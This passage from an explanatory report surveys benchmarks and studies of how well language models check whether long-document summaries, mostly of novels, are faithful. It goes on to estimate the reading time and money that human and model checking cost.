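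| ProLong 8B, trained on short stories | 63.0% | 24.1% |
| ProLong 8B, trained on whole books | 75.0% | 32.3% |

On NoCha, the small models scored below the guessing rate before training and about seven points above it afterward, which is still less than half of o1-preview's 67.4%. Pham and colleagues think scores on the two tests differ so much because CLIPPER's claims depend on events important enough to appear in an outline, whereas the people who wrote NoCha's claims often used small details. That seems right, so the 76% measures only how well the model checks the kind of event that another model would put in an outline.

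NoCha also has longer books, and most of them are recent. CLIPPER's books include classics such as *Alice in Wonderland*, so a model may remember some of the plots. To test this, the researchers gave the untrained models only the title and author of each book, and none of them got any pairs right. This doesn't rule out memory of the plots, because a model that gives every claim the same verdict scores zero whatever it remembers. In a second, more convincing check, the trained models saw the claims with no book or title and scored 14% to 25%, so they hadn't simply learned to recognize how false claims are worded.

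Much of the gain on CLIPPER's own test may have little to do with long texts. Training on stories averaging 742 tokens raised the ProLong model's score from 23.9% to 63.0%, about three-quarters of the gain from training on whole books. A model can learn from short stories to compare each detail of a claim with the text and to give a clear verdict. But the version trained on short stories scored no better than guessing on NoCha.

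### Training on single chapters worked better

Pham and colleagues also trained ProLong separately on 8,000 chapter-level claims and 8,000 book-level claims. The version trained on chapter-level claims got 80.2% of the chapter-level pairs and 78.2% of the book-level pairs right. The version trained on book-level claims got 75.2% and 74.8%. Training on both kinds, with twice as many claims, gave 75.0% overall, so adding the book-level claims does not seem to have helped.

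The researchers suspect that models this small can't learn much from the more complex claims, but they did not try larger models. The advantage on book-level pairs is about 17 pairs out of 500, which could be chance.

The model did almost as well on book-level pairs as on chapter-level ones, whichever claims it trained on. Its accuracy also did not decline steadily as the relevant chapters got further apart. NoCha also gave no good evidence that scattered facts are harder for a model than facts in one passage. Two events ten chapters apart may be only slightly harder to check than two events in the same chapter, provided the model has the whole book.

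### More false claims missed than true ones rejected

The trained Qwen model accepted 97 false book-level claims and rejected 37 true ones. The paper gives the total as 1,000 pairs in one place and 1,000 claims in another. It also states that only half of the test's 1,000 pairs are book-level.

The other figures suggest that there were 500 pairs rather than 1,000. The model got only the false claim wrong in 95 pairs, which leaves two pairs with both claims wrong and 35 with only the true claim wrong. These 132 failed pairs would mean an accuracy of 73.6% out of 500, close to the model's overall score of 73.9%, but 86.8% out of 1,000. So the model most likely missed 19% of 500 false claims and rejected 7% of 500 true ones.

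If a summary has 25 claims and two are unfaithful, then at these rates the model would, on average, catch 1.6 of the errors and flag 1.7 faithful claims, so about half of its flags would be wrong. Errors in real summaries may also be harder to spot than CLIPPER's altered details.

Pham and colleagues take the result as a sign that models generally have more trouble with false claims than with true ones. In NoCha, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly erred by rejecting true claims.

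In the 95 pairs where the model got only the false claim wrong, the altered detail was most often an event (43%) or a person (32%), and rarely a feeling or attitude (4%). The researchers don't report how many false claims altered each kind of detail, so these shares don't show which kind was hardest to detect.

### PRELUDE: does an invented past fit the novel?

In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a task that comes closer to judging a character as a whole. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o to invent episodes from earlier in the lives of characters in 13 novels. People who had read the books several times then labelled 795 of these episodes as consistent or inconsistent with the novel.

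In one episode, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studies an ancient Indian medical text in Goa. The annotators rejected the episode because he never shows any expertise in medicine or poisons and doesn't speak Hindi, reasons a reader can't check by looking up one line.

*PRELUDE* tests whether a model can find conflicts with the novel, not whether it can detect missing support, so its task differs slightly from checking a summary. An invented episode never has support in the novel and would be unfaithful in a summary even if it fitted the character perfectly.

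Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the episodes need evidence from several parts of the book. They appear to have counted every episode except the 94 that a single detail contradicts. The 88% therefore includes all 434 consistent episodes, which is reasonable because a checker has to consider the whole novel to be sure nothing conflicts. Of the 361 episodes that did conflict with the novel, 74% were not contradicted by any single detail.

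Three new readers judged 100 of the cases. The table compares their results with those of some of the best systems on the same cases. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers checked the reasoning only for each system's best run.

| Who judged | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 69% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with excerpts | 66% | 47% |
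| DeepSeek-R1, from memory | 65% | 47% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, searching the web | 63% | 51% |

One false claim about *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* has a captain named Wu Anguo give a famous treatise on strategy to the warrior Taishi Ci. The annotators rejected it because the novel portrays both men as fighters and never as strategists. A model also rejected it, but reasoned wrongly that Wu Anguo could not have served at Beihai because he appears only in the battle at Hulao Pass. In fact he fought in that battle for Beihai's forces, so the model had misunderstood the one passage that mentions him.

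The gap between people and models is hard to interpret because the readers knew the books well, while none of the models had the full text of a book. The models worked from memory, from web searches or from 40 excerpts totalling about 20,000 tokens, roughly 5% of an average novel in the collection. They would probably have done better with the full text, though the study can't show by how much.

Across all 795 cases, the excerpts raised GPT-4o's score from 57.8 to 62.9 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.1 to 60.7. The score is the average of a model's F1 for the two verdicts. Models given excerpts often rejected an episode over a minor or debatable discrepancy.

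Karpinska and colleagues suspected that retrieval did badly on NoCha's whole-book claims partly because the excerpts were out of story order. But when Yu and colleagues put their own excerpts in story order, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.9 to 60.1. This result is from only one model on a different task, but it suggests that excerpt order is not the main problem.

### Judging each chunk, then the full text

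A checker that reads a source in pieces can miss evidence that is split between them, and one that reads everything at once may overlook a detail. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, combine the two approaches. They call their method retromorphic testing, which means checking a program's output by tracing it back to the input. It works like this:

1. A model splits a text into claims without seeing the source.
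2. The model compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the source, normally 25 sentences long, and decides whether each chunk supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
3. A fixed rule combines these verdicts. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the claim counts as contradicted for now. Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough to count it as supported.
4. The model judges the claim again with the entire source. If a chunk seemed decisive, the model also receives that chunk as a hint and checks whether the surrounding text changes its meaning.

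In the researchers' example, the source gives the terms of a free trial, and the claim is that verified new users can extend it once by seven days. One sentence limits the extension to the free trial, another restricts it to new users who verify their identity, and a third gives its length. No chunk contains all three, so the first pass finds no support. The second pass combines the three sentences and accepts the claim.

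On 408 answers and summaries, the method had an F1 score of 0.776 for detecting texts with at least one unfaithful claim. The best rival, a commercial product from Vectara, scored 0.424. But GPT-4o mini, the small model the method used, scored 0.727 when simply prompted once to mark the unsupported parts, so the full method added only about 0.05. Its advantage was larger in marking the exact words that were wrong, where it scored 0.40 against 0.08.

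The full-text stage added 0.036 to the F1 score on this set. On a larger set of 2,675 texts, it caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, and F1 did not change. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger model, GLM-4.7, raised F1 by 0.11 on the first set and lowered it by 0.05 on the larger one, so the choice of model had a larger effect than the full-text stage.

These sources were short, so the results may not carry over to books. In particular, the rule that one contradicting chunk outweighs all the others could reject many more true claims in a longer text. Suppose each chunk has a 1% chance of wrongly seeming to contradict a true claim. With three chunks, the first pass would reject about 3% of true claims. A novel of 6,000 sentences would give about 400 chunks, and if the mistakes were independent, the first pass would reject about 98%. The full-text stage would then have to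 reverse nearly all of those verdicts.

*LongNovel* provides some evidence that such mistakes add up. In one set-up, a program cut each summary into small pieces, matched them with excerpts, and rejected the summary if any piece failed. For texts of 100,000 tokens, this lowered DeepSeek-V3's balanced accuracy from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 scored about 75% with or without the method, probably because it made fewer mistakes on each piece.

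### What a high score on the usual datasets shows

Both of these test sets come from RAGTruth, one of the nine datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch examined. They sorted the reasoning into six patterns: matching a passage directly (by far the most common), drawing out an implication, noticing missing evidence, combining information, noticing that a claim is broader or narrower than the source, and checking a procedure step by step.

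The mix of reasoning patterns varied a lot between datasets. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, about half of the claims required combining information. Fewer than 1% involved noticing missing evidence, compared with more than 70% in FactCheck-GPT. Step-by-step checking accounted for at most about 0.9% of claims in any dataset. An average over all nine datasets can hide a weakness in any of the less common patterns.

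A high score is therefore good evidence that a checker can find a relevant passage in a short source and tell whether it matches the claim, but weak evidence that it can judge a trend across 30 chapters or notice an exception 200 pages later. Errors by Rao and Callison-Burch's own checker support this. It wrongly accepted a claim because of overlapping words in 5.3% of all general examples, and failed to combine information in 4.6%. Far fewer claims required combining information, so its failure rate on those was probably much higher. However, the checker had only a billion parameters, and a larger one might fail in other ways.

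A checker that relies on matching can misjudge even a simple claim. A specialized model with seven billion parameters rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the source gave the temperature as 212°F. The smaller checker, which writes out its reasoning, accepted the claim, although its reasoning included the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F.

Wrong labels can also distort scores. The original annotators marked 86 unfaithful passages in the 408 RAGTruth texts, and a later review marked 865. Under the old labels, a checker that found errors the annotators had missed would have lost points for false alarms, so a high score could partly mean that the checker missed the same errors.

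### Where newer models stand

Fiction.liveBench tests whether models understand long stories from Fiction.live, a site where writers share their work. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 36 questions about 30 stories, and answering them depends on following the order of events, what characters know, and what a story implies. Each story comes in several shortened versions that keep the key details, so models can be tested on the same question at different story lengths.

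OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, answered every question correctly at 128,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark*. The Decoder later reported that o3's score dropped sharply at 192,000 tokens, while a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady. The test has so few questions that Gemini's 90.6% is only about three answers short of a perfect score.

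By 2025, leading models could evidently connect a few important details in a long story. But if a question can still be answered when the story is cut to almost nothing, its answer can't depend on surveying the whole text. Fiction.liveBench is therefore little evidence of whether models can check claims that use "always" or "increasingly", or claims about a novel's overall message. There seem to be no published results for the leading models of late 2026, and because a model had already scored perfectly at 128,000 tokens in 2025, the benchmark can't measure further progress at that length.

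The public part of NoCha has also become less useful as a test. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged 80% of its claims correctly without any text from the books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The most relevant test from 2026 is *LongNovel*, which included open models of up to 32 billion parameters and some larger commercial models. Each model read consecutive chapters and a summary of them, then decided whether the summary was faithful overall. The table gives balanced accuracy by length of text.

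| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 79% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 57% | 61% | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 77% | 77% | 80% | 76% |

The scores for the longest texts come from only 100 summaries, so each could easily be off by about eight points. Still, DeepSeek-V4 Flash shows no sign of getting worse as texts get longer. On texts of 64,000 tokens or more, combining its verdicts by vote with those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than using it alone.

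As with CLIPPER, a small model improved a great deal when trained on errors like those in the test. Many of these errors were planted by a model that rewrote human-written summaries to include one to three types of error. Qwen3 8B trained only on ordinary model-written summaries scored just 58% on texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but 71% at 100,000. The 76% to 80% in the last row may therefore overstate how well it would find errors that nobody had planted. The test is also fairly lenient, because a summary rated 3 out of 5 for consistency counts as faithful.

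The researchers read some of the models' answers on the longer texts to see what went wrong. Some models flagged a faithful sentence and then proposed a correction identical to it. Others pointed out an error but concluded there was none. Models also sometimes failed to recognize that a general statement correctly summed up a series of actions or conversations. Judging a claim about a character's arc or motive requires this step, but *LongNovel* doesn't report how often models failed at it, and no study of the newest models seems to have measured it either.

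## What it costs to check a whole-document claim

For now, a person who needs to be sure of a claim about a character's arc or a report's overall message still has to check it herself. The time this takes is roughly

T = R + n × t

where R is the time needed to read the source once, n is the number of claims, and t is the time each claim takes after that. A reader can check a local claim by looking up one passage, so she avoids R. A single whole-document claim can cost her all of it. Once she has read the source, each further claim costs only t, so someone who reads a book to check one claim about its theme might as well check the rest of the summary too.

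Some whole-document claims take less than the full R to check. Suppose a summary states that a character never lies, but she lies once, at a random point in the book. On average, a reader will find the lie halfway through. If there are three lies at random points, the reader will find the first after about a quarter of the book. If the claim is true, the reader has to finish the book to confirm it.

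### Reading time and checking time

Kim and colleagues paid each reader $200 per book to check five summaries, which took about 11 hours. That comes to $40 and 2.2 hours per summary, or $1.65 and 5.4 minutes per claim. Generating each summary cost an average of only $2.22 in model fees. The readers also had to quote evidence and explain their verdicts, so someone who only wants a verdict could work faster. The readers' times varied, with a standard deviation of more than six hours per book.

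These figures leave out R, because the readers had already read the books for pleasure. Their instructions said they shouldn't need to reread a book to judge most of the claims. If these books have the same ratio of tokens to words as NoCha's, they average about 94,000 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies and estimates that adults read English fiction silently at an average of 260 words a minute. At that speed, R is about six hours. Someone who hadn't read the book would need about 8.2 hours to check one summary, and would spend nearly three-quarters of that time reading the book.

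Six hours may be too low. Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute, so reading would take about five to eight hours without breaks. Karpinska and colleagues put the time for an average book at 8 to 10 hours or more, and the people who read whole books for Wu and colleagues took over 12. If R is 8 to 12 hours, reading makes up 78% to 85% of the total. Reading faster would not help much, since research cited by Brysbaert found a severe loss of understanding above 1,000 words a minute.

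R matters much less for short sources. A story in *STORYSUMM* takes about three minutes to read. A 6,000-word scientific article takes about 25 minutes at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. Kim and colleagues' readers spent longer than that on five claims. Reading a whole paper takes so little time that there is little reason to check its main conclusion against the abstract alone.

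### Checking several summaries of one book

A reader who checks several summaries of the same book needs to read the book only once. The table uses six hours for R and 2.2 hours for each summary.

| Summaries checked | Total hours | Hours per summary | Share spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 73% |
| 2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 58% |
| 5 | 17 | 3.4 | 35% |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 12% |

A newcomer's average time per summary can't fall below 2.2 hours, however many summaries of the document she checks. At the readers' pay of about $18 an hour, her check would cost about $150 for one summary, or $62 each for five. Paying for the reading would have added about $2,850 to the $5,200 that Kim and colleagues spent. Spreading the reading over several summaries helps researchers who compare models, but an ordinary user usually has just one summary.

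Karpinska and colleagues also saved money by hiring people who had already read the books. They paid a second group of readers $1.66 to $2.77 per claim to check NoCha's labels, a total of $285 for 152 claims about six books. The claim writers earned roughly $18 to $30 an hour. At those rates, paying the second group to read the books first would have added about $4.50 to $7.50 per claim, more than the check itself cost.

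Even finding out which claims need the whole book costs money. Karpinska and colleagues paid readers $2 per pair of claims to label how much of the book was needed to check them. Such fees don't include the time of the researchers, two of whom each spent about 160 hours working with the writers on NoCha's 1,001 pairs.

### What a spot-check misses

The summaries in Kim and colleagues' study contained about 24 claims on average. Suppose two of the 24 are wrong and a reader checks five at random, which takes 27 minutes if she can look them all up. Her chance of finding at least one error is

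1 − (19/24 × 18/23) = 38%

The first fraction is the chance that one of the errors is not among the five claims she checks, and the second is the chance that the other isn't either. She has less than a 4% chance of finding both. She would need to check seven claims for an even chance of finding at least one error, and 17 for a chance above 90%.

This calculation assumes she can correctly judge any claim she picks. In practice, a reader in a hurry will probably pick claims that are easy to look up. The next table shows her chance of finding at least one error if 12 of the 24 claims are local and the other 12 have to be checked against the whole document.

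| Where the two errors are | Five claims chosen from all 24 | Five claims chosen from the 12 local ones |
|---|---|---|
| Both in local claims | 38% | 68% |
| One in each kind | 38% | 42% |
| Both in whole-document claims | 38% | 0% |

A reader who checks only local claims is more likely to find a local error, but she cannot find errors that only the whole document would reveal. She would miss two wrong statements about a book's themes no matter how many local claims she checked.

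Choosing claims to check at random avoids this blind spot, but it is rarely quick. If the summary contains 12 whole-document claims, a random choice of five claims will include at least one of them 98% of the time, and if it contains only four, 64% of the time. When it does, the reader has to read much or all of the book, skip the claim, or accept it because some passage seems to fit. If she skips it or accepts it on that basis, she is again checking only local claims.

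### What a model charges for the same work

Checking with a model used to be expensive. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested whole-text prompting on 723 claims about seven books and paid about $1,070 for Claude 3 Opus and $720 for GPT-4 Turbo. That is $1.48 and $1.00 per claim, compared with the $1.65 per claim they paid people who already knew the books.

The cost was so high because the researchers sent the entire book with every claim. A person can read each book once and then check all its claims, but the researchers sent a whole book 723 times. The seven books total about 690,000 tokens, and the researchers paid for roughly 71 million.

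Prompt caching largely removes this repetition. The provider stores the processed text and charges much less when a later request reuses it, so the cost again has the form R + n × t. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the cost of storing a text as 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal input price for an hour. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices per million tokens as $8 for input, $0.20 for cached text and $40 for output. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the corresponding prices for Gemini 4 Argon as $4, $0.20 and $20 from December 1, 2026. For GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models that OpenAI lists, they are $0.10, $0.01 and $0.50.

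The table estimates what the 723 checks would cost at these prices. The last column adds 500 tokens of written reasoning per claim.

| Model | Book sent each time | Book cached | Cached, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $567 | $21 | $35 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $284 | $17 | $24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $7 | $0.80 | $1 |

These figures are rough because they assume that the claims are spread evenly over the books and that the checks run close enough together for the text to stay in the cache. The number of tokens in the same text also varies between models. Long reasoning would raise the cost more than any of these factors. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 2,000 tokens per claim, the total would be about $79, most of it for output.

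Even so, the price has fallen by more than 90% since 2024, and the model is far more capable. Running 24 checks on one summary of an average-length book with Claude Fable 5.2, using 500 tokens of reasoning for each, would cost a little over $2. Paying a newcomer at the readers' rate to do the same checks would cost about $150.

### Why a cheap checker still leaves work for people

Even when a model checks claims at a low price, someone has to spend time dealing with its mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Opus flagged 72 of the 723 claims. At 5.4 minutes each, a person who knew the books could review the flagged claims in about six and a half hours, instead of spending 65 hours on all 723. But the model also missed 28 errors, and finding them among the 651 claims it approved would take another 59 hours.

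The saving is also much smaller for someone who hasn't read the book. Claude 3 Opus flagged about a tenth of the claims, or two or three in a typical summary. Reviewing only those would reduce n and cut a reader's checking time from 2.2 hours to about 13 minutes, but it wouldn't reduce R. If even one flagged claim needs the whole book, a newcomer still has to spend six hours reading, so her total falls by only about a quarter, from 8.2 hours to 6.2.

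A good explanation can sometimes reduce R as well. If the model quotes a sentence that plainly contradicts the claim, a person can check the claim by reading that passage and the pages around it. This doesn't work when the model's only explanation is that nothing in the book supports the claim.

The best current models probably miss fewer errors than Claude 3 Opus did, but a checker has to be very good before people can rely on its approval. Suppose a summary has two errors and the checker catches each independently. At Claude 3 Opus's rate of 59%, it would catch both errors 35% of the time. At 90%, it would catch both 81% of the time, so nearly one in five such summaries would still contain an error. People miss errors too, as *STORYSUMM* showed, so paying a person for the full T doesn't guarantee an error-free summary either.

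### When the full cost is worth paying

Someone who just wants to know what is in a book has no reason to check a summary of it in full. Reading the book takes about six hours, and checking the summary afterwards brings the total to about eight. For someone who needs a summary to give to other people, writing one may take no longer than checking one. Wu and colleagues' workers took a little over an hour to write a summary after reading the book, while Kim and colleagues' readers spent 2.2 hours checking a summary.

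A full check makes more sense when many people will rely on the same summary. If 100 people use it, 8.2 hours of checking comes to about five minutes per person. A publisher, court or medical society that issues an AI summary can therefore justify a check that no single reader could.

It can also make sense for one person with an important decision to make. Checking is worth the money if

chance of a serious error × cost of acting on it > cost of the check

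If a summary has a 10% chance of getting a document's overall conclusion wrong, a check that costs $150 is worth paying for when acting on the mistake would cost more than $1,500. If a lawyer does the check at $300 an hour, it costs nearly $2,500, and the threshold rises to about $25,000. Both thresholds assume that the checker would find the error, so the real ones are somewhat higher.

A person can often save time by checking only the claim her decision depends on. If that claim is local, she might need five minutes instead of two hours. If it concerns the whole document, leaving out the other claims saves her very little, because she still needs about six hours to check it.

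The fastest way to check is to ask someone who already knows the source, such as a paper's author, the lawyer who negotiated a contract or a colleague who has just read the report. For that person R is zero, and checking the whole summary takes about two hours. Such people can be hard to find. Kim and colleagues found it difficult and expensive to recruit several people who had read the same book.

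Someone who knows the source well can check a whole-document claim faster than a claim about a detail, because she may remember a novel's main theme better than a minor date.
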